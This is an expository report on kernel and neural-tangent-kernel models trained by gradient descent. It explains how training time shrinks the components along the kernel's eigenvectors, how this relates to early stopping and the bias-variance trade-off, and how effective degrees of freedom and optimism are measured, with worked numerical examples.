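# Spectral shrinkage and effective complexity in kernel and neural-tangent-kernel models trained by gradient descent

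## What is a kernel model, and when does training a neural network amount to fitting one?

A kernel model learns a function from examples. It measures how similar a new input is to each training input, and its prediction is a weighted sum of those similarities. Statisticians understand such models well because the predictions depend linearly on the training labels. Neural networks are much harder to analyse because their outputs depend on a very large number of parameters through many nonlinear steps. However, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that a neural network trains like a kernel model in the limit of infinitely wide layers, if its weights start at the right scale.

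Gradient descent fits some patterns in the labels quickly and others slowly. If training of a kernel model stops early, the model reproduces the fast patterns almost in full and the slow ones only in part. This partial reproduction is called spectral shrinkage. The sum of the reproduced fractions over all the patterns measures the model's effective complexity, which is roughly the number of parameters it is in effect using.

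### Regression with noisy labels

In a regression problem the data are n inputs x_1, …, x_n, each with a numerical label y_i. The usual model of such data, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, adopt in their review of the field, is

y_i = g(x_i) + ε_i.

Here g is the unknown target function, and the ε_i are independent random errors with mean zero and variance σ². An input might be a patient's age and medical history, and its label an imperfect laboratory measurement of the concentration of some protein in the blood. The aim is to find a function f that is close to g.

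The training error of f is its average squared error on the labels it was fitted to, (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))². It is a poor guide to quality, because a flexible enough model can bring it to zero by reproducing the noise. Suppose instead that the laboratory measured the same n patients again. The values g(x_i) would be unchanged and the noise would be fresh. The average squared error on these new labels is the in-sample error, and its expected value is

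σ² + (1/n) Σ (g(x_i) − f(x_i))².

The out-of-sample error is the average squared error on new patients from the same population, σ² + E[(g(x) − f(x))²]. No model can remove σ², so theorists mostly study the second term.

In-sample and out-of-sample error can differ considerably. A function that passes through every noisy label has zero training error and an in-sample error of about 2σ² (one σ² from the noise in the training labels, which it has fitted, and one from the noise in new labels). Its values between the training inputs affect neither of these errors, but they determine its out-of-sample error. Results for new inputs are also harder to prove. For example, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference*, prove a guarantee for their early-stopping rule with the inputs held fixed, and need extra regularity conditions to extend it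 to new inputs.

### Kernels and the kernel matrix

A kernel is a function k(x, x') that measures the similarity of two inputs. It must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning that Σ c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) is never negative for any choice of points x_i and numbers c_i. A common example is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Any kernel can be written as an inner product k(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x'), where φ(x) is a possibly infinite list of features computed from x.

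The kernel matrix K is the n by n table of the values k(x_i, x_j). An eigenvector of K is a vector that K only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Suppose two inputs have k(x_1, x_1) = k(x_2, x_2) = 1 and k(x_1, x_2) = 0.8, so the rows of K are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying K by (1, 1) gives (1.8, 1.8), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2). The eigenvalue is 1.8 for the part of the labels that the two points share and 0.2 for the difference between them. Any pair of labels is a sum of multiples of these two eigenvectors. For example, (3, 1) is 2 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (1, −1). If the two inputs were identical, the eigenvalue for the difference would be zero, and no kernel model could give them different predictions.

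From here on, s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ s_n denote the eigenvalues of K/n, which are 0.9 and 0.1 in the example. We divide by n because the leading eigenvalues of K grow with the number of examples, while those of K/n approach the population eigenvalues. These are the eigenvalues of the kernel operator, which maps a function h to the function E[k(x, x')h(x')], where the average is over the true distribution of the input x'.

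### Ridge regression and gradient descent

There are two standard ways to fit a kernel model. Both start from a model that is linear in the features, f(x) = φ(x)·θ, where θ is a vector of parameters. Ridge regression picks the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ (y_i − φ(x_i)·θ)² + λ‖θ‖².

The penalty strength λ discourages large parameters. If Φ is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the training inputs, the solution is θ = (ΦᵀΦ + nλI)⁻¹Φᵀy, and a standard matrix identity turns this into Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y. The product ΦΦᵀ is just K. The prediction at any input x is then

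f_λ(x) = k(x, X)(K + nλI)⁻¹y,

where k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the n training inputs. The features have dropped out, so the formula works even when there are infinitely many of them. As λ shrinks to zero the model fits every label exactly, provided K has no zero eigenvalue.

Gradient descent uses no penalty. It starts at θ = 0 and repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the loss (1/2n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))². With step size η, each step adds (η/n)Φᵀ(y − f(X)) to θ, where f(X) is the vector of the model's values at the training inputs. Multiplying by Φ shows what this does to the fitted values: each step adds η(K/n)(y − f(X)) to them. Now let the steps become very small and define the training time t as the number of steps times η. The result is gradient flow,

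df_t(X)/dt = (K/n)(y − f_t(X)),

and at any other input the prediction changes at the rate (1/n) k(x, X)(y − f_t(X)). For labels (3, 1) in the two-point example, the gap in the shared level closes at a relative rate of 0.9 per unit of time, and the gap in the difference at 0.1, nine times more slowly. Because K never changes, each eigenvector evolves on its own and the equation has a closed-form solution. Gradient descent with finite steps behaves similarly as long as η is below 2/s_1; above that, the error along the leading eigenvector grows with every step.

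Papers scale the loss differently. Li and colleagues and Jacot and colleagues average it over the data, as above. Yao and colleagues sum it, so their rates are the eigenvalues of K, which are n times larger than the rates here, and one unit of their training time corresponds to n units here.

### The neural tangent kernel

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that is not linear in its parameters θ. Under gradient flow on the same loss, the chain rule still gives an equation of the same form:

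df_t(x)/dt = (1/n) Σ Θ_t(x, x_i)(y_i − f_t(x_i)), with Θ_t(x, x') = ∇f(x; θ_t)·∇f(x'; θ_t).

The gradients are taken with respect to the parameters. The function Θ_t is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Θ_t(x, x') is large when a parameter change that moves the output at x' also moves the output at x in the same direction. The equation is exact, but it is not yet a kernel model. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the NTK depends on every parameter, changes during training, and is random because the initial parameters are random.

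The link to kernel models comes from a first-order expansion around the starting parameters θ_0:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0)·(θ − θ_0).

The right-hand side is linear in θ, though usually not in x, and its features are the network's gradients with respect to θ at the start of training. Gradient flow on this linearised network is exactly kernel gradient flow with the fixed kernel Θ_0. According to *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020), the tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters. Training a network therefore amounts to fitting a kernel model when the expansion stays accurate until training ends.

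A network with one hidden layer shows how this can happen. Let

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j h(w_j·x),

with m hidden units, trainable weights a_j and w_j, and an activation function h such as tanh. Its NTK is

Θ(x, x') = (1/m) Σ_j [h(w_j·x) h(w_j·x') + a_j² h'(w_j·x) h'(w_j·x') x·x'].

This is an average over m units with independent random weights, so by the law of large numbers, a wide network starts with nearly the same kernel whichever weights are drawn.

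During training, the gradient for each weight carries a factor 1/√m, so each weight moves by order 1/√m. The output sums m of these changes, each multiplied by another 1/√m, so it changes by order one, which is enough to fit the labels. But the kernel is an average whose terms each change by about 1/√m, so the kernel also changes by only about 1/√m. As m grows, the kernel therefore changes less during training, while the network can still learn.

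### The infinite-width theorem

Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. They draw all weights from a standard normal distribution and divide the sum entering each unit by the square root of the previous layer's width. The activation function must have bounded first and second derivatives. They then let the hidden widths go to infinity one after another, with the training set fixed. In this limit, the NTK at the start of training converges to a deterministic kernel that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. The NTK also stays at that limit over any finite training time, provided the accumulated error signal stays bounded, as it always does for squared loss.

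Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, extended the result to unlimited training time and gave a convergence rate in the width. They assume hidden layers of equal width m, squared-error loss, and a limiting kernel matrix whose smallest eigenvalue s_n is above zero. Jacot and colleagues had shown that this last condition holds for distinct inputs on a sphere when the activation is not a polynomial. The step size must also be below 2/(s_1 + s_n), after converting from the paper's summed loss. Then, with probability as close to one as desired over the random initialisation, the network and its linearised version differ by order 1/√m throughout training at any given input of length at most one. The NTK on the training inputs also changes by at most order 1/√m.

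The proof has to avoid circular reasoning. The kernel stays nearly constant only if the parameters move little, the parameters move little only if the error shrinks fast, and the error shrinks fast only if the kernel stays nearly constant. Lee and colleagues consider a ball around the starting parameters in which the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at least a third of its limiting value. While the parameters remain in the ball, the error shrinks exponentially, which bounds the total distance the parameters can travel. For large m, this bound is less than the ball's radius, so the parameters never leave the ball.

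*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, November 2026) formalises this kind of argument for networks with one hidden layer and smooth bounded activations such as tanh. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step, and it gives explicit widths. With 16 training inputs in 8 dimensions, about 2 × 10⁸ hidden units suffice to bring the starting kernel close enough to its limit, but the proof requires more than 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to keep it there during training. Kernel-like behaviour may well begin at far smaller widths, since Lee and colleagues saw close agreement at a width of 2,048 on a small image task.

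The smoothness conditions exclude ReLU, the common activation max(0, z), because its slope jumps at zero. Jacot and colleagues suspected that these conditions were not strictly needed. Li and colleagues describe a later result by Lai and co-workers that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gap to the kernel model becomes arbitrarily small over all inputs and training times at once.

Unlike an ordinary kernel model, the network starts from a random function f_0 instead of zero, so training fits the kernel model to the differences y_i − f_0(x_i) and adds f_0 back. After unlimited training, the prediction is the λ → 0 limit of kernel ridge regression plus a random term that vanishes at the training inputs. Creating the hidden units in identical pairs with opposite output weights removes this term, because the paired units cancel and the network starts at exactly zero. Zhu's theorem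 relies on this initialization.

### Losses and scalings without a fixed kernel

Squared loss matters because the kernel approximation can fail under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which compares predicted class probabilities with the true class. If each example belongs to one class with certainty, cross-entropy approaches its minimum only as the outputs go to infinity, which takes the parameters far from their starting values. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) proves that the NTK then fails to stay uniformly close to its limit over training. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways to prevent this, a penalty on the distance from the starting parameters and label smoothing, which gives every class a positive target probability.

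The theorem fixes the number of layers while the width grows, so its result may also not hold when depth increases too. Seleznova (2024), in *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, let depth and width grow together and found that, for many choices of initialization variance, the random variation in the NTK increases exponentially with depth.

Great width is not enough by itself, and it is not even necessary. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace the effect to the scale of the model's output. They use the term lazy training for any case in which a model follows its linearised version throughout training, and they show that for squared loss this happens when

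κ = ‖f_0 − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is small. Here Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the model with respect to its parameters at the start. Multiplying the model by a large constant α divides κ by α, as long as the initial error stays bounded. Almost any smooth model that starts with zero output can therefore be made lazy, at any width.

In the network with one hidden layer, κ shrinks as the width m grows if the factor in front of the sum is 1/√m, but it need not if the factor is 1/m. With the 1/m factor, each unit contributes so little to the output that its parameters have to move a distance of order one before the network can fit the labels, and the kernel changes as they move. In the infinite-width limit, training follows a different, nonlinear equation, called the mean-field limit.

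*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) generalises this contrast to a family of rules for how the layer multipliers, starting variances and learning rate change with width. Every stable rule under which the network learns leads to either a fixed kernel or feature learning, but not both. In feature learning, the hidden layers change what they compute from the input. In a fixed-kernel network, they stay close to their random starting state, and training only reweights features that were already there.

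## How does training time act as a filter on the kernel's eigenvalues?

Under gradient flow, a kernel model's error on the training labels splits into one part for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix. Each part decays exponentially at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue.

### One equation for each eigenvector

Let R_t = y − f_t(X) be the residual, the vector of gaps between the labels and the fitted values at time t. The labels stay fixed, so the gradient flow equation for the fitted values becomes

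dR_t/dt = −(K/n)R_t.

These are n coupled equations, because the gap at one training input affects how fast the model closes the gaps at the others. The eigenvectors uncouple them. Since K is symmetric, it has n eigenvectors u_1, …, u_n of length one at right angles to each other, with (K/n)u_i = s_i u_i. Write c_i(t) = u_i·R_t for the component of the residual along u_i. Taking the inner product of both sides with u_i, and using the symmetry of K, gives

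dc_i/dt = −u_i·(K/n)R_t = −((K/n)u_i)·R_t = −s_i c_i.

The solution is c_i(t) = exp(−t s_i) c_i(0). If the model starts at zero, the first residual is y itself, so c_i(0) = u_i·y. The model has fitted whatever is no longer in the residual:

u_i·f_t(X) = (1 − exp(−t s_i)) u_i·y.

The shrinkage factor for direction i is 1 − exp(−t s_i), where t is the training time and s_i is the eigenvalue for that direction. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) give this result for linear regression in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. It also applies to kernel models because they are linear in their features.

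In the two-point example with labels (3, 1), the eigenvalues are 0.9 for the shared level and 0.1 for the difference. At t = 5 the factors are 0.99 and 0.39. The model has fitted a shared level of 1.98 out of 2 and a half-difference of 0.39 out of 1, so it predicts about 2.37 and 1.58, which are much closer together than the labels.

The factor is close to t s_i when t s_i is small, reaches 0.63 at t = 1/s_i and passes 0.95 at t = 3/s_i. So 1/t acts as a soft threshold. The model has mostly fitted the directions with eigenvalues well above 1/t. Along each direction with an eigenvalue far below 1/t, it has fitted only a small fraction of the target's component, roughly proportional to the eigenvalue. If an eigenvalue is zero, its factor stays at zero however long training lasts.

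The running example for the rest of this report has five training inputs and eigenvalues 4, 1, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01. Its shrinkage factors are:

| Eigenvalue s_i | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

Each tenfold increase in training time lowers the threshold 1/t by a factor of ten. The spread of the eigenvalues therefore determines how gradual learning is. If all five eigenvalues were equal, their factors would rise together, and stopping early would only scale down the whole fit.

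The factors depend on the kernel, the training inputs and the training time, but not on the labels, so the same filter applies to signal and noise. Early stopping helps only if the signal lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. With many common kernels, these eigenvectors vary slowly across the input space, so training fits broad trends before fine detail.

### Finite steps

In practice, gradient descent takes steps of some size η. Each step multiplies the residual by I − ηK/n, which means that it multiplies the component along u_i by 1 − η s_i. After k steps, the shrinkage factor is

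1 − (1 − η s_i)^k.

For small η this is close to the gradient flow factor at time t = kη. In the running example, 100 steps of size 0.1 give factors of 0.920 and 0.394 for the eigenvalues 0.25 and 0.05, while gradient flow at t = 10 gives 0.918 and 0.393. Ali and colleagues use a general result from numerical analysis to bound the distance between the two paths, but their bound grows exponentially with training time. Comparing the filters directly shows that, when η s_i is small, the two factors for direction i differ by at most roughly a fifth of η s_i, and the difference vanishes as training continues.

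The largest eigenvalue determines which step sizes work. In the running example s_1 = 4, so the critical step sizes are 1/s_1 = 0.25 and 2/s_1 = 0.5.

If η is below 1/s_1, the multiplier 1 − η s_i lies between 0 and 1 for every nonzero eigenvalue, so the corresponding filter factors rise steadily towards 1, slightly faster than under gradient flow.

If η lies between 1/s_1 and 2/s_1, the multiplier for the leading direction is negative but smaller than 1 in size. The model overshoots the labels along u_1, then undershoots, and the swings die out. With η = 0.4 the multiplier is −0.6, and the factor over the first four steps is 1.60, 0.64, 1.22 and 0.87. A factor above 1 amplifies the labels instead of shrinking them. The amplification matters only if training stops very early or η is close to 2/s_1. At η = 0.4, the error along u_1 is below 1% of its initial size after ten steps.

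If η is above 2/s_1, the residual along u_1 changes sign at every step and grows. With η = 0.6 the multiplier is −1.4, and after ten steps the residual along u_1 is 29 times its initial size, while the other four directions converge normally. At exactly 2/s_1, the residual along u_1 still changes sign at every step, but its size stays the same.

Because of this limit on η, directions with small eigenvalues are learned slowly. With η = 1/s_1, direction i needs about s_1/s_i steps to reach a factor of 0.63, which is 400 steps for the smallest eigenvalue here.

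The step size can also change during training. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, take t to be the sum of all the step sizes so far. They assume that the steps never increase and never exceed 1 or 1/s_1, and prove that the factor for direction i then lies between ½ min(1, t s_i) and min(1, t s_i). Up to a factor of two, the filter therefore depends on the step sizes only through their sum. Training is faster with momentum, where each update also carries over part of the previous one. Allerbo (2023), in *Fast Robust Kernel Regression through Sign Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, shows that in the limit of small steps, momentum of strength γ replaces t by t/(1 − γ) in the filter, so momentum of 0.9 reaches the same fits in a tenth of the time.

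### Predictions at new inputs

At a new input x, the prediction changes at the rate (1/n)k(x, X)R_t. The residual is now known at every moment, so adding up these changes from time 0 to t gives the prediction. Along u_i, the residual c_i(0) exp(−τ s_i) adds up to c_i(0)(1 − exp(−t s_i))/s_i. For a model that starts from a function f_0, this gives

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + Σ (1 − exp(−t s_i)) (u_i·(y − f_0(X))) ψ_i(x),

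where ψ_i(x) = k(x, X)u_i/(n s_i).

The function ψ_i extends the eigenvector u_i from the training inputs to all inputs. Its value at the training input x_j is the j-th entry of u_i, because k(x_j, X)u_i is the j-th entry of Ku_i = n s_i u_i. The same n shrinkage factors therefore control the predictions everywhere. If s_i = 0, k(x, X)u_i is zero for every x, and the term drops out. In the units used here, Allerbo's matrix form of the sum for f_0 = 0 is k(x, X)K⁻¹(I − exp(−tK/n))y.

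Small eigenvalues are dangerous because of the division by n s_i. To fit one unit of the labels along u_i, the model needs a parameter vector of length 1/√(n s_i). In the running example, this length is 0.22 for the eigenvalue 4 and 4.5 for the eigenvalue 0.01. Fitting the same amount of noise therefore takes parameters twenty times larger for the smaller eigenvalue, and large parameters can change the predictions a lot between the training inputs. Early stopping limits this effect. Training to the end multiplies the component along u_i by 1/s_i, which grows without limit as s_i shrinks, whereas stopping at time t multiplies it by (1 − exp(−t s_i))/s_i, which never exceeds t.

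For a neural network in the fixed-kernel regime, f_0 is the random starting function. Collecting the terms that contain it gives its contribution to the prediction at time t:

f_0(x) − Σ (1 − exp(−t s_i)) (u_i·f_0(X)) ψ_i(x).

The sum is the prediction of a kernel model that starts at zero and is trained for time t on the labels f_0(X). The remainder is the part of the random starting function that this model has not reproduced. On the training inputs, its component along u_i shrinks by the factor exp(−t s_i), but at other inputs some of it usually remains however long training continues.

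Pairing the hidden units, as in the previous section, removes this random error. Another way is to subtract the starting function and train f(x; θ) − f(x; θ_0). Because f(x; θ_0) is constant during training, subtracting it does not change the gradients or the NTK, but the model starts at exactly zero. This requires keeping a second copy of the network with its initial weights. A third option is to average the predictions of M networks trained from independent random weights, which divides the variance of this error by M if the starting function has mean zero and the networks are wide enough to share the same kernel. From here on, we assume the model starts at zero.

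### Bias and variance on the training inputs

Consider the noisy labels y_i = g(x_i) + ε_i from the previous section, with the training inputs held fixed. Let b_i = u_i·g(X) be the component of the target along u_i, and z_i = u_i·ε the component of the noise. Because the eigenvectors are orthonormal, each z_i has mean zero and variance σ², like each ε_i, whatever the eigenvalue. The signal is usually spread unevenly across the eigenvectors.

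Write q_i = 1 − exp(−t s_i) for the shrinkage factor. The model fits q_i(b_i + z_i) along u_i, and the correct value is b_i, so its error is

q_i(b_i + z_i) − b_i = −(1 − q_i)b_i + q_i z_i.

Squaring this, taking the expectation over the noise and averaging over the directions gives the expected squared distance from the target:

(1/n) Σ [exp(−2t s_i) b_i² + (1 − exp(−t s_i))² σ²].

This is the expected in-sample error minus the unavoidable σ². The first term in each bracket is the squared bias, which comes from signal the model has not yet fitted, and the second is the variance, which comes from noise it has fitted. *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (Averyanov and Celisse, 2020) gives the same decomposition for any method that works through shrinkage factors.

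As training continues, the bias falls and the variance rises in every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the bias ends at zero and the variance at σ². The model then fits every label, so its in-sample error is 2σ², as given in the previous section.

To see the trade-off in numbers, give the running example a noise variance of 1 and a target whose squared components b_i² are 36, 9, 4, 0.25 and 0.01, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The average squared bias and the variance are then:

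| Training time t | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.85 | 0 | 9.85 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The error is lowest near t = 6. It rises slowly after that, because the remaining noise lies along eigenvectors that the model learns slowly.

A single training time is a compromise between the directions. Direction i on its own would do best with a factor of b_i²/(b_i² + σ²), which balances its signal against its noise. Gradient flow reaches this factor at

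t = ln(1 + b_i²/σ²)/s_i.

For the five directions, these times are 0.9, 2.3, 6.4, 4.5 and 1.0. At t = 6 the model has slightly overfitted four of the directions and underfitted the third. This compromise works well here because the signal is strong where the eigenvalues are large. If the largest component, 36, belonged instead to the eigenvalue 0.01, that direction would need a training time of 361, by which time the model would have fitted the noise in the other four almost completely.

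Kernel theorists often rule out such cases by assuming that the target has the form φ(x)·θ*, with a vector θ* of limited length. Then b_i² equals n s_i times the squared component of θ* along the matching direction in feature space, so the signal is small wherever the eigenvalue is small. Since s exp(−2ts) never exceeds 1/(2et), where e ≈ 2.718, the average squared bias is at most ‖θ*‖²/(2et). Raskutti and colleagues use this inequality in their proofs. The bound holds for every kernel, whereas the growth of the variance depends on the eigenvalues.

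In a simulation from the same paper, the error falls and then rises. Raskutti and colleagues placed 100 inputs evenly between 0 and 1, took the V-shaped target |x − 1/2| − 1/2, and added noise of variance 1. With steps of size 0.25, the error on the training inputs reached its minimum by about 20 steps, or t = 5, for both a Gaussian kernel and the kernel min(x, x'). For evenly spread inputs, the population eigenvalues of min(x, x') are 4/((2i − 1)²π²), so the first three are about 0.405, 0.045 and 0.016. At t = 5 their factors are about 0.87, 0.20 and 0.08. The noise was large relative to the target, and the model with the lowest error had learned little beyond the first direction.

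These formulas do not carry over directly to new inputs, where the bias depends on the eigenfunctions of the kernel operator under the true input distribution. When the training inputs are a random sample, those eigenfunctions differ from the eigenvectors of K/n. No single change of coordinates diagonalises both the operator and K/n, so the error no longer splits into separate directions.

### From Landweber iteration to spectral filters

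The filter is older than machine learning. In 1951 Landweber proposed an iteration for a class of integral equations in which the data are a smoothed version of an unknown function. Recovering a sharp image from a blurred one is a problem of this type. Written with a matrix A, an unknown x and data b, the iteration is

x_{k+1} = x_k + ωAᵀ(b − Ax_k).

This is gradient descent on a squared error with step size ω. Setting A = Φ/√n and b = y/√n gives the kernel version, in which AᵀA and K/n have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The textbook *Rank-Deficient and Discrete Ill-Posed Problems* requires ω to be positive and less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, the same limit as above.

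Smoothing almost erases some patterns in the unknown function, so inverting it exactly greatly magnifies the corresponding part of the data, along with any measurement error. Stopping the iteration early avoids this. Strand (1974), in *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration*, analysed how the iteration responds to each singular function of the smoothing operator (singular functions play the role of eigenvectors for operators that are not symmetric). Strand also inserted another operator into each step and gave a quantitative method for choosing it, so that users could shape the response. Ali and colleagues report that by 1989 researchers were using early stopping to train neural networks and had found it effective.

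Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, connected the two lines of work by showing that kernel gradient descent is Landweber iteration on an equation that the random sample only approximates. They described early stopping as a low-pass filter, by analogy with an electronic filter that passes slow signals and blocks fast ones.

They also bounded the error at new inputs. Their proof compares the real training path, which uses the sample, with an ideal path, which uses the true distribution of inputs and labels. Both start at zero. The ideal path approaches the target as training continues. With constant steps, the gap between the paths is at most of order t/√n, so it may widen with training but narrows with more data. The bound comes from stopping when this gap balances the ideal path's remaining distance from the target. The resulting learning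 rates were not the best possible, and Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto report that Bauer, Pereverzev and Rosasco had since reached the best rates for targets inside the kernel's function space, using a different decomposition of the error.

Gradient descent is one member of a larger family. Lo Gerfo, Rosasco and colleagues (2007), in *Spectral Algorithms for Supervised Learning*, took a range of methods that mathematicians had designed for unstable equations and turned them into learning algorithms. Their argument is that the principle that stabilises the inversion of a matrix also prevents overfitting. A model that fits every label multiplies the component of the data along u_i by 1/s_i. Each method in the family replaces 1/s by a tamer function G_λ(s), where λ sets the strength of the regularisation, and its shrinkage factor is s G_λ(s). Averyanov and Celisse list the conditions that G_λ must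 meet:

- G_λ(s) is at most a constant times 1/λ, so no component of the data is magnified without limit.
- The shrinkage factor s G_λ(s) stays below a fixed constant.
- The shrinkage factor tends to 1 as λ tends to 0, so weak regularisation leads to a full fit.
- The unfitted fraction 1 − s G_λ(s), multiplied by s^ν, is at most a constant times λ^ν, for all positive ν up to some limit. This limit is the method's qualification.

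Gradient flow with λ = 1/t meets all four conditions. Its function G_λ is (1 − exp(−ts))/s, which is at most t, and its factors lie between 0 and 1 and tend to 1 as t grows. For the last condition, s^ν exp(−ts) is largest at s = ν/t, where it equals (ν/e)^ν t^(−ν). This bound holds for every ν, so gradient flow has unlimited qualification. Ridge regression, whose factor is s/(s + λ), has a qualification of 1. Spectral cut-off, another member of the family, keeps the directions with eigenvalues above λ in full and discards the rest, so its filter lacks the gradual transition of gradient flow.

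## How many parameters is a partly trained kernel model in effect using?

Statisticians measure the complexity of a kernel model trained by gradient descent by how strongly its fitted values respond to the training labels. A model whose fitted values follow every label closely is complex, however many parameters it has. Counting parameters, the simplest measure of a regression model's complexity, does not work here because a kernel model may have infinitely many parameters and, if training stops early, has fitted many directions only in part.

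### A definition based on covariance

Hold the training inputs fixed, and imagine drawing the label noise many times and refitting the model each time. The effective degrees of freedom are

df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(f(x_i), y_i),

where f(x_i) is the fitted value at x_i. Each term measures how far a label pulls its own fitted value along with it.

If a model predicts the average of all n labels everywhere, each label has weight 1/n in its own fitted value, so each covariance is σ²/n and df = 1. If the model averages the labels of the k nearest training inputs, that weight is 1/k and df = n/k. A model that reproduces every label has df = n.

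*Degrees of Freedom* (2023) credits Ye (1998) and Efron (2004) with developing this definition. Ye's version adds up the rates at which each expected fitted value changes with the true mean of its own label. For normally distributed noise, this sum equals the value given by the covariance formula. It also suggests a way to estimate df for any fitting method by changing some labels slightly and refitting. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Zhou and Landsittel, 2026) does this for small neural networks.

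The definition also accounts for complexity that a parameter count misses. Best subset regression, for example, tries many combinations of features and keeps the one that fits best. Its df exceeds the number of features it keeps, because the search itself adapts to the noise. *Degrees of Freedom* calls this excess the "search cost".

### The sum of the shrinkage factors

Kernel gradient flow is a linear smoother, meaning its fitted values are Sy for a matrix S that does not depend on the labels. The label y_i has weight S_ii in the fitted value f(x_i), and the noise in the other labels is independent of y_i, so Cov(f(x_i), y_i) = S_ii σ². The effective degrees of freedom are therefore the trace of S, tr S, which is the sum of its diagonal entries.

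For gradient flow, S = I − exp(−tK/n). Its eigenvectors are those of K, and its eigenvalues are the shrinkage factors. Since the trace of a matrix equals the sum of its eigenvalues,

df(t) = Σ (1 − exp(−t s_i)).

The same formula holds for a wide network that starts from a random function f_0. The starting function adds a term to the fitted values, but this term is independent of the label noise, so it does not change the covariances.

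In the two-point example, the factors at t = 5 are 0.99 and 0.39, so df = 1.38. Both diagonal entries of S are half of df, 0.69, and both off-diagonal entries are 0.30. If the first label rises by 1, the model's prediction rises by 0.69 at the first input and by 0.30 at the second.

In the running example with eigenvalues 4, 1, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01, df is 1.89 at t = 1, 3.41 at t = 10 and 4.63 at t = 100. It is 3.09 at t = 6, where the error was lowest. Gradient descent gives 3.410 after 100 steps of size 0.1, almost the same as the 3.407 that gradient flow gives at t = 10.

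Because 1 − exp(−x) is never more than x, df(t) is at most t Σ s_i. The sum Σ s_i of the eigenvalues of K/n is the average of k(x_i, x_i) over the training inputs, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. A Gaussian kernel model trained to t = 10 therefore has at most 10 effective degrees of freedom, even with a million training examples.

### Why it makes sense to call this a number of parameters

Ordinary least squares on p linearly independent features, with p at most n, is also a linear smoother. Its matrix S is the projection X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X is the n by p matrix of features. A projection keeps some directions in full and removes the others, so its eigenvalues are all 1 or 0. Here p of them are 1, so df = p.

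The shrinkage factors of a kernel model usually lie strictly between 0 and 1, so their sum, df, need not be a whole number. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) discusses this sum for regularised regression and points out that a large gap in the spectrum makes S almost a projection. The same is true for gradient flow. If the eigenvalues were 4, 1, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the model would have a df of 2.00 at t = 10, and its fitted values would nearly match those from least squares on the first two eigenvectors.

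*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) compares df with other measures of complexity, such as VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. Those two apply to a whole class of models, whereas df applies to one fitted model and depends on how it was trained. For example, a linear model fitted by least squares has a much larger df than one fitted by ridge regression with a strong penalty, though both have the same Rademacher complexity.

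### How far training error understates the real error

In *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, Efron (1986) studied how far a model's training error falls below its true error, and called this difference the optimism of the fit.

For squared error, the expected optimism on the training inputs depends only on df, the noise variance and n. Take one training input with label y and fitted value f, and let y* be a new label for the same input, with the same mean and fresh noise. Expanding both squares gives

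E(y* − f)² − E(y − f)² = 2E(yf) − 2E(y*f),

because y and y* have the same mean square and the f² terms cancel. The model never used y*, so y* is independent of f, and E(y*f) = E(y)E(f). The right-hand side is therefore 2Cov(f, y). Averaging over the n training inputs gives

expected in-sample error − expected training error = (2σ²/n) df.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model was fitted, so the result holds for every method. For least squares on p features, the optimism is 2σ²p/n. Patil and colleagues use this to interpret df as the number of features that would give least squares the same optimism as the model. At t = 10, the running example has the same optimism as least squares with 3.41 features would, if fractional features were possible.

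With σ² = 1 and n = 5, the optimism in the running example is 0.4 × df. For the target used in the previous section, the expected errors are:

| Training time t | df | Training error | Optimism | In-sample error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.85 | 0 | 10.85 |
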